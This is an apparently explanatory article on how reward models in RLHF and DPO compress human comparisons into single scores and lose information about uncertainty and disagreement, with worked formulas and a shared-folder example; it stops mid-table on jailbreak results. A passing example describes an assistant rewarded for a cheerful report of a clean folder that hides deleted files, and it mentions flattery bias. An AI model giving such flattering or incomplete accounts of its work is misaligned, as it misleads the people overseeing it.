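# How Reward-Trained AI Systems Ignore Their Uncertainty About Human Values

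## How AI systems learn what people want from scores and comparisons

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to "clean up the shared folder" that they use with several colleagues. The assistant could delete the old files, move them to an archive, or ask which ones still matter. Each is a fair reading, and the right one depends on things the person didn't say, such as how much the group would mind losing an old draft, or whether a question would annoy them more than the clutter does.

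How the assistant acts in such a case depends heavily on how its developers trained it. Today's assistants begin as language models, networks that predict the next piece of text, and then go through further training that makes some kinds of answer more likely. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the assistant's training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. Most people can tell which of two replies is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good reply.

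### Reward, policy and reward model

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that training is meant to maximize. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its outputs or actions. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise, and its policy is the rule that turns a temperature reading into "heater on" or "heater off". The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, over many rounds of trial and error, settles on a rule that earns more reward.

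An engineer wrote the thermostat's reward as an exact formula, but no such formula exists for the shared folder. RLHF instead uses a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is and expresses this as a single number. This reward is an estimate, but the training that follows treats it the same way it would treat the thermostat's formula.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

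Developers usually first teach the language model to answer questions by having it imitate example answers. They then show people a prompt with two of the model's answers and ask which is better. Some interfaces also record how strongly a person prefers one answer. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, annotators placed each judgment on an eight-point scale. Lambert notes that the developers reduced these judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model, so a hesitant choice counted the same as an emphatic one.

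The next step turns choices into scores. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The chance that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in relation to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

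Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison it computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the network to bring the average loss down. The loss is close to zero (about 0.05) when the chosen answer leads by three points and large (about 3.05) when it trails by three. At the end there is one network, and for any prompt and answer it gives one number. Statisticians call this a point estimate: a single best guess, with no statement of how far off it may be.

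Developers then train the policy against that number. Let x be a prompt, y an answer that the policy π produces, and π₀ the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in what the policy writes.

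This objective has a known exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divided by Z(x), which only makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a single point higher, that answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. With no penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring answer every time, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

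Developers cannot compute this solution directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. They approximate it with reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them, and shifting the network slightly towards those that scored well.

### Newer methods that still end in one number

RLHF in this form is now one of several training stages. Some newer methods change where the judgments come from, and others change how training uses them. This raises the question of whether any of them avoids reducing judgments to a single score.

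Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution so that the score appears on the left:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. This gives a loss that developers can use to train the policy directly, with only the comparisons as data. The reward is now implicit in the policy. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is than the starting model to give it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that this comparison with the starting model also keeps the KL penalty implicitly. DPO removes the separate reward model but still relies on a point estimate of the reward.

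Other methods replace the human judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF. Rubrics are more detailed than these principles. Lambert reproduces one written for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has ten items, some strict (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and some looser (engaging language, no padding). A language model grades each answer against the list, and the grade serves as the reward. When a task has a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, developers use no judge and reward any answer that passes the check.

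Agents, which take many actions in a row, often get less feedback per decision. In the set-up Lambert describes for training models to use tools, the agent works through the whole task and then receives a single reward. In the shared folder example, that one number would have to cover every file the assistant opened, moved or deleted.

Some of these methods produce much more trustworthy scores than others. A check on a mathematics answer leaves little doubt about the question it tests, while a rubric for tasteful writing leaves plenty. In both cases the policy receives only a number, which doesn't show how trustworthy it is.

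### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Back at the shared folder, the assistant may not know whether a backup of the old files exists. That is doubt about a fact, and a look at the backup server would settle it. It may also not know whether the group would rather lose a few drafts or put up with the clutter, and nothing on the server settles that. This is value uncertainty: an agent's uncertainty about what the people it serves want or would endorse. (Reinforcement learning has its own technical use of the word "value", for an estimate of future reward. Lambert warns that research papers often let the two senses run together.)

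The line is not perfectly sharp, since what a colleague wants is also a fact about the colleague, but it matches a distinction in the mathematics. The standard objective of reinforcement learning averages the reward over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so an agent that is unsure about the backup has a principled way to account for that uncertainty. However, the objective takes the reward function as given and does not average over what the reward might be.

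Doubt about that function can come from several places, and they call for different remedies.

A reward model may have too little data about some situations. For example, its training comparisons may include thousands about emails and none about shared drives. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, notes that developers train these models on a finite set of comparisons drawn from the enormous domain of natural language. The resulting uncertainty is usually called epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons that fill these gaps reduce it.

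Annotators may disagree about what an AI should do. Half might archive the old files and half might delete them. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would measure that split more precisely without removing it. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term, aleatoric uncertainty, for uncertainty that comes from noise in the data itself. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word when two people choose differently and both mean it. But the Bradley–Terry model, as *RewardUQ* explains, assumes that a single fixed score underlies all the judgments and attributes every departure from it to chance.

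**A wrong model of how judgments relate to values.** Everything above assumes that people's choices reflect a hidden score, as Bradley and Terry supposed. Raheja and Pochhi describe how this assumption fails. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different feature decides each comparison, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, even though people had a clear favourite in each.

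The link can also break for less mathematical reasons. Lambert lists biases that enter preference data, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that flatter the reader, and notes that the layout of the options on a screen can change what people choose. An annotator who sees only the assistant's closing message might prefer the run that ended with a cheerful report of a clean folder, but would have objected on seeing the list of deleted files. With more data of the same kind, the estimate becomes more certain but no closer to what the annotator cares about, so a statistical measure of how much data supports a score would not reveal the problem.

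### Calibration

The Bradley–Terry model produces probabilities, which researchers can check against people's actual choices. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a reward model gave one answer about a 70% chance of winning in each of a set of pairs, and people chose that answer in about 70% of them, the model is well calibrated in that range. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap between the predicted and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

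Good calibration is useful but easy to overrate, because it describes averages over many predictions rather than the reliability of any particular one. If each pair is counted once in each order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is also measured against people's recorded choices, so a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about what people value if those choices are a poor guide to their values.

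### What standard training leaves out

Standard training does not record how well supported a score is, so later steps cannot take this into account. *RewardUQ* says that reward models in general give "pointwise" predictions and neglect epistemic uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues describe the conventional reward model as deterministic, with a single number as its output. The exact solution for the policy depends only on the starting model's probability, the score and β. It therefore treats two answers with the same values identically, even if one score is based on thousands of relevant comparisons and the other is extrapolated from comparisons that are not very similar.

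A Bradley–Terry probability of 50% can mean that the developers have too little data to predict which answer people prefer, or that they have ample data and people divide evenly. The first case might call for collecting more comparisons and the second for finding out which sort of person is asking, but the probability alone does not distinguish them.

The KL penalty is a better candidate, because developers do use it to guard against a reward model that is wrong in places. However, it measures distance from the starting model. Greater distance often means less evidence, because the comparisons usually involve answers of the kind the starting model writes, but not always. For example, the starting model might routinely delete old files, so deleting them would incur almost no penalty even if hardly any comparisons bear on whether people want it. The same β also applies to every prompt, regardless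 of how much evidence there is for it.

An assistant trained in the standard way may still ask about the folder. If annotators liked clarifying questions in similar situations, those questions will have earned high scores, and the assistant will have learned to ask them in conversations that look like this one. Those conversations may not be the ones in which its estimate of what people want is uncertain.

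## How fitting a single score discards doubt

The comparisons used to train a reward model contain a good deal of information about how far to trust each score. For any pair of answers, a reader could count the relevant comparisons and see how lopsided they are. The fitted score keeps almost none of this. With only two answers, we can work out by hand how this information is lost.

### Seven in ten and 700 in 1,000

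Suppose ten people compare an assistant that archives the old files in the shared folder with one that deletes them, and seven prefer archiving. In a second survey, 1,000 people make the same comparison and 700 prefer archiving.

Write g for the score gap, r(archive) − r(delete). If k out of n people prefer archiving, the total loss is

L(g) = −k · log σ(g) − (n − k) · log σ(−g).

The slope of this curve is n · σ(g) − k, which is zero when σ(g) = k/n. The best gap is therefore the one whose predicted probability equals the observed share:

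g = ln(k / (n − k)).

For seven out of ten this gives ln(7/3), about 0.85. For 700 out of 1,000 it gives ln(700/300), which is the same number.

With 1,000 comparisons, the loss rises steeply as g moves away from 0.85, while with ten, a wide range of gaps fits almost as well. The curvature at the loss's lowest point, n · σ(g) · (1 − σ(g)), measures this steepness. One divided by the square root of the curvature is the standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the survey. It is 0.69 for ten people and 0.07 for 1,000. As probabilities, the usual 95% interval runs from about 38% to 90% in the small survey and from 67% to 73% in the large one. The small survey is therefore compatible with most people preferring deletion. Even if the public were evenly split, seven or more people out of ten would favour archiving about 17% of the time.

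This kind of fitting, called maximum likelihood, returns the location of the lowest point and drops the curvature, though Bayesian reward models keep an approximation of the curvature. If β is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the policy formula then turns the gap of 0.85 into archiving being about 4,800 times as likely as deleting, for both surveys. Across the ten-person interval, the formula's result would range from deleting being about 160 times as likely as archiving to archiving being more than three billion times as likely as deleting.

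Sample size does have some effect during fitting. In a network that scores many answers with the same weights, 1,000 comparisons influence those weights a hundred times as much as ten, so where the two surveys conflict, the scores fit the larger one more closely. Sample size therefore changes the score, but the score doesn't show how large the sample was.

### A pair with one label

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that each answer in reward-model data typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Public chatbot rankings use the same Bradley-Terry model but have far more comparisons per item. The ranking described in the paper covers 130 chatbots and draws on 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot appears in more than 26,000 on average.

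When k and n are both 1, the formula for the best gap divides by zero. The loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), and its slope, −1 / (1 + e^g), is negative for every value of g, so a larger gap always fits better and no finite gap is best. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.31 at one, 0.05 at three and 0.00005 at ten. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state that, in general, the gap that minimises the expected loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain. A single label has the same effect as certainty because the observed share is 100%.

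*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single comparison can make the fitted scores badly wrong. Three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first is compared with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That single comparison favours the first option with probability 0.73, which makes the fitted gap between the first and third plus infinity. With probability 0.27 it favours the third, the gap is minus infinity, and a policy trained on the scores chooses an option whose true score is 0. The 1,000 other comparisons do not prevent this. Maximum likelihood converges on the true scores when every pair accumulates comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem with uneven coverage in which the fitted scores have at least a 9% chance of predicting preferences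 arbitrarily badly.

The KL penalty looks like the natural safeguard. Dividing the policy formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z(x) and leaves

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · exp(g / β).

A larger β shrinks the exponent, but only by a fixed factor. A gap of 100 at β = 10 shifts the odds as much as a gap of 10 at β = 1. If g grows without limit, so do the odds, and the probability of B goes to zero for every β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and noted that it holds even when people are not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three people sampled at random will all choose A about half the time, and the fitted scores will then imply that nobody wants B.

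They also tested this in a small DPO simulation with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. The comparisons gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, the policy gave only the top-ranked answer at every penalty strength they tried.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives training a finite target. Training moves the log-odds between the chosen and rejected answers 1/(2β) away from their value in the starting model, then stops. If two answers start out equally likely and the preference for one is unanimous, IPO gives that answer a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1, while fully trained DPO gives it 100% in both cases. So β again controls how far training moves the model. But the target is the same whether the unanimous preference comes from one person or 1,000, and if the labels are mixed, seven in ten leads to the same policy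 as 700 in 1,000.

### What keeps the gaps finite

Real reward models do not output infinite scores, partly because developers stop training early. They usually make a single pass through the comparisons because, as Zhu and colleagues note, error on held-out comparisons can rise after that. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that in ordinary RLHF, a reward model that has not fully fitted its data is a large part of what keeps the policy near its starting point, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Stopping early limits the score gap, but the size of the gap then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which are the same for well-supported and poorly supported pairs.

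Developers can also regularise, which means penalising extreme values. If they add a penalty of λg²/2 to the total loss for a pair, the best gaps are as follows.

| Labels favouring archiving | No cost | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 1.63 | 0.40 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With the weaker penalty, one person's choice produces nearly twice the gap that 1,000 people's choices do. The stronger penalty puts the three cases in a sensible order because it shrinks a gap more when there is less data behind it. Well-chosen regularisation can therefore make the gap partly reflect the amount of evidence. But a gap of 0.40 could still come from one label, or from thousands of labels that split about 60 to 40.

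Shared weights are probably the most important reason. A reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than storing a separate score for each answer, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its players and budget before it has played a match. A comparison between two emails about refunds thus affects the scores of thousands of similar emails, and where labels on similar pairs conflict, training produces scores somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues prove that a network fitted this way predicts preferences with an error that shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, even if no pair appears twice, provided the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features.

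Evidence from trained models supports this. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same public dataset from Anthropic, shuffling the order each time, and averaged their score gaps for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap pointed against the recorded label, so those labels had not driven their gaps towards infinity. Many of the labels may have been mistakes. When GPT-4 judged a validation set, it agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 pairs whose labels the reward models contradicted most strongly, and on 96% of the 500 they supported most strongly. The runaway fit did appear in easier data, the tenth of the pairs with the strongest preferences. There, training loss quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, and the model picked up superficial patterns.

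Shared features help less with unusual answers. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee about average error on comparisons like those in the data, which tells us little about the error on an answer unlike any of them. If the data contains no comparisons about shared drives, deleting files still gets a score, perhaps from a general preference for short, decisive replies.

A finite error in a score can also be enough to dominate what a policy writes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider scores with a maximum of R. Under the KL penalty, training can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a second penalty that rises faster with distance from the starting model lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

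### What a label leaves out

A single label gives very little information about the preference behind it. Suppose 51% of people would choose archiving over deleting, and 99% would choose a correct answer over gibberish. A developer asks one person about each pair. In both cases, the most likely record is one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the two records enter the loss identically. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores should be 0.04 for the first pair and 4.6 for the second.

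Labeling the same pair repeatedly would reveal the two shares, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair. A network can recover some of the difference from similar pairs, because their labels conflict when preferences are nearly even but not when they are one-sided.

Even if we knew exactly what share of people prefer one answer to another, we wouldn't know how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same gap. They prove that no training method using only "A is better than B" labels can always find the model that a developer would most prefer. The labels rank the answers to each prompt but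 don't determine how to weigh a better answer to one prompt against a worse answer to another. Training makes these trade-offs anyway. In one DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts they tracked ended up with a higher loss than at the start.

An alternative to collecting plain choices is to ask annotators how much the better answer is worth to them. Five annotators said what they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than ordinary labelling. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Some advantage was expected because only the first model had seen any amounts. The annotators also never had to spend real money. Still, the result shows that the amounts carry information about strength of preference that a Bradley–Terry model fitted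 to plain choices did not recover.

A more common approach is to have annotators grade their preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) reviews how developers have used these grades. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, trying values from 0 for the weakest grade to 3 for the strongest. The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. With a single label, neither change creates a finite best gap, because the loss still always falls as the gap grows.

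Soft labels behave differently. Here the developers replace "A won" with a probability, for instance 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better", and the loss becomes

−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g).

This is lowest at a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest, so the gaps stay finite and reflect the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers make the probabilities up. They propose learning the cut-offs between grades from the data instead, and their models predicted the annotator's grade to within one level about 85% of the time. They also prove that, without regularisation, their own losses have no finite solution if the model can place every training example in its correct grade.

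Grades recover some of the strength of a preference, but they do not measure how much evidence there is for it. One annotator's "significantly better" does not show whether other annotators would agree.

### Ten scores for the same answer

If the data only loosely determine a score, training again on the same data should give a different one. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tested this in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google, on about 50,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets. They then used the models to score answers from the ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

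Banerjee and colleagues computed the variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer. The variances ranged from about 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in all four parts. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of two points, and a two-point difference multiplies an answer's odds by about seven when β is 1. They also found that the gap between the preferred and rejected answers varied substantially from model to model. This matters because only differences between scores have meaning, so models whose scores differ only by a constant are equivalent.

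The size of this spread is hard to interpret because of how the models were trained. Banerjee and colleagues describe ten independently trained reward models, but their appendix shows that they trained one full model, froze it, and fitted ten separate output layers on top, each with 2,048 weights. They trained all ten layers on the same batches of comparisons, for half a pass through the data. Fitting such a layer is ordinary logistic regression, which has no separate local minima for different layers to reach, so much of the spread probably reflects random starting values that the short training had not yet erased. On the other hand, the spread leaves out differences in the features themselves, which can vary between whole models but are identical for all ten layers. A fuller test would train whole models from different starting points, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with 25 models.

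The ten models that Wang and colleagues trained come closer to that, and their spread looks smaller. For a request for a singer's home address, the average gap in favour of refusing was 9.2, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so all ten models scored the refusal higher. For two nearly identical replies about a running routine, the average gap was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so which reply scored higher depended on the order of the training data. Both pairs came from the training set, where agreement should be easiest.

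Benchmark accuracy can hide such differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data efficiently, reports that reward models trained from five random seeds varied by only about 0.011 in overall score on RewardBench 2, but by 0.072 in a category that depends on subtle preference differences. This kind of benchmark mainly checks which answer scores highest, while the policy formula also depends on the size of every gap between scores.

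Banerjee and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring such differences with three options, where the worst option had the noisiest score. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, a policy optimised on the scores alone did worse than random choice 39% of the time. A policy that also accounted for how noisy each score was did worse than random choice only 0.15% of the time, but the simulation supplied the exact noise levels, which no developer has.

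They repeated the comparison with GPT-2, a small, old language model, using the spread of the ten output layers' scores as the noise estimate and a larger reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Of 80 policies trained the usual way, 29% scored below the untrained model, compared with 5% of 80 policies whose penalty was stronger where the ten scores disagreed. The second method therefore produced fewer bad runs, but the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

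## What happens when people disagree

In the surveys about the shared folder, 30% of people preferred deleting the old files. The fitted score does not show why. Those people might want something different from the majority. They might also have followed different instructions, or had no real preference and picked an answer because the form required one. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so its training treats all these cases alike.

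*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the date, the rating instructions and a momentary lapse of attention.

Disagreement is common in the data that developers use. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets with several human judgments per item. In one, 43% of answers received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. In the other, raters chose opposite answers as better overall in 46% of pairs. Raters agreed more often about harmlessness, and were unanimous on 87% of examples.

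### Fitted scores follow a voting rule

When people want different things, usually no single set of scores reproduces all their choices, although the Bradley–Terry model assumes that one does. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting the model then finds the set of preferences it can express that is closest to those choices, measured by KL divergence.

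Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the alternatives.

The proof is short if every pair of answers appears equally often and each answer can take any score. Write p(a, c) for the share of people who prefer a to c. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

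Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other answer c. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Now add one half to both sides, as if a had tied with itself. The left side becomes h(r(a)), where h(x) is the sum of σ(x − r(c)) over all the answers. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with x, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

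An answer that a majority prefers to every alternative can still get a lower score than one of them. Suppose 60% of people rank archiving the old files first, asking second and deleting last, while 40% rank asking first, deleting second and archiving last. Archiving beats each alternative by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers asking to deleting, so asking wins 70% of its comparisons on average and scores higher than archiving, which wins 60%. If the dataset had left out deletion, archiving would have scored higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even when, in every pair, the majority favours the answer with the higher average benefit.

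People can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 60% could move archiving to the top by claiming to prefer deleting to asking, which would cut asking's average to 40%.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often the choice of alternatives affects the ranking. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups liked each option, and computed Borda counts for different mixes of alternatives. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With an even mix, the Borda count put the third option on top, although it was only the second or third choice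 of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. These results depend on a model that turns survey answers into rewards. But the Borda count itself depends on the mix, and collecting more comparisons with the same mix does not change that.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Low-income students then miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

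Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 20. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so including it is better on average. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the answer that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If β is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the trained policy leaves the information out about a million times as often as it includes it.

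The result is the same if people choose less consistently. This matters because the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own gains and losses. High-income users then choose the version with the grant 27% of the time, and low-income users choose it almost every time. Overall, that version wins 42% of comparisons, for a fitted gap of −0.34, which still favours leaving the information out. A gain of 3 already makes someone choose an answer 95% of the time, so raising it to 20 adds little to the count.

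Averaging over people does not always go wrong in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. The college example does not meet this condition, because family income matters far more for answers about grants than for most others.

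### What comparisons cannot reveal

A different fitting method would not solve the problem. Suppose the low-income users gained 1 from the information instead of 20. Everyone would make the same choices, so the dataset would be identical, but the average benefit would fall from 3.2 to −0.6. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same output in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend this to any continuous model of noisy choice. The noisy version of the example illustrates their result because the same 42% could come from a population in which everyone finds the information slightly unhelpful.

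Single comparisons also can't show what types of rater there are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers raters who score answers by a weighted sum of features, such as length and tone. Suppose half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite. If the first half choose A with probability σ(g), the second half choose it with probability σ(−g), and the average is always 50%. A population split evenly between people who love long answers and people who hate them therefore produces the same comparisons as one in which nobody cares about length.

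Asking each person to choose among three answers can separate these cases. If people have strong, opposite tastes, few will pick the medium-length answer. For example, if each step in length raises or lowers a rater's score by three points, about 5% will pick it, compared with 33% if nobody cares about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and sufficiently varied answers. Many varied comparisons from each person would also work, but the number required grows with the number of features, which is large for a realistic reward model.

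In a test with simulated raters, the practical gain was modest. For two groups with opposite personalities, three-way choices raised accuracy to 58.4%, from 51.5% for one group and 55.0% for the other. Models trained with the true group labels reached about 76% and 77%.

A rater's own uncertainty can also be hidden context. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all produce an even split:

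| Population | Same person asked twice | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and chooses at random | disagrees with themselves half the time | nobody uses it |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | always gives the same answer | nobody uses it |
| Nobody can decide, but the form requires a choice | disagrees with themselves half the time | everyone uses it |

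Asking people the same question again therefore identifies lasting disagreement between them, while letting them abstain identifies forced choices. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in their model, developers need both methods to tell all three apart. They also measure lasting disagreement as twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves, which is 0 for the first population and 1 for the second. The measure assumes that only stable preferences link a person's two answers, so it would overstate lasting disagreement if raters remembered their first answers. The experiments used only synthetic data.

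These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Developers can average out random choices, but they may need to provide different answers for different people when a split lasts, and have the system ask the user when many people abstain.

Knowing which type of rater gave each label can make the average reward recoverable. Suppose one rater of each type judges every pair, and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of each rater's odds, so their logarithm is the sum of each rater's score gap. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO that learns only from unanimous judgments and converges on the best policy for the average reward. They prove that with more than three types of rater, any similarly direct loss that converges on that policy must discard every judgment on which the types disagree.

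This can waste a lot of data. In the noisy college example, a panel of four high-income users and one low-income user would unanimously favour the grant information only about once in 190 tries. Training a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the scores would avoid the waste, but it requires more training and enough data on every type.

### Distributional preference learning

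Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context without recording it. Their 2023 method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, which define a bell curve. The loss when people choose a over b is

loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

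where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The fraction inside is the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. A gap of 1 gives a 92% chance of choosing a if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. The network can therefore fit divided judgments by widening the spread as well as by shrinking the gap.

The other version, which is categorical, spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores, so the distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the chosen answer beats one drawn for the rejected answer, counting a tie as half a win.

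They tested both versions on the public Anthropic dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Mixing the two sets hides which instruction applied. They measured the effect with r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest comes from the spread of scores within each answer, so a lower r² suggests more hidden context.

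| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² on the combined data, so they detected the mixture without information about which instruction applied. But the values are hard to interpret on their own, because an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other.

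The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, Siththaranjan and colleagues checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
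|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
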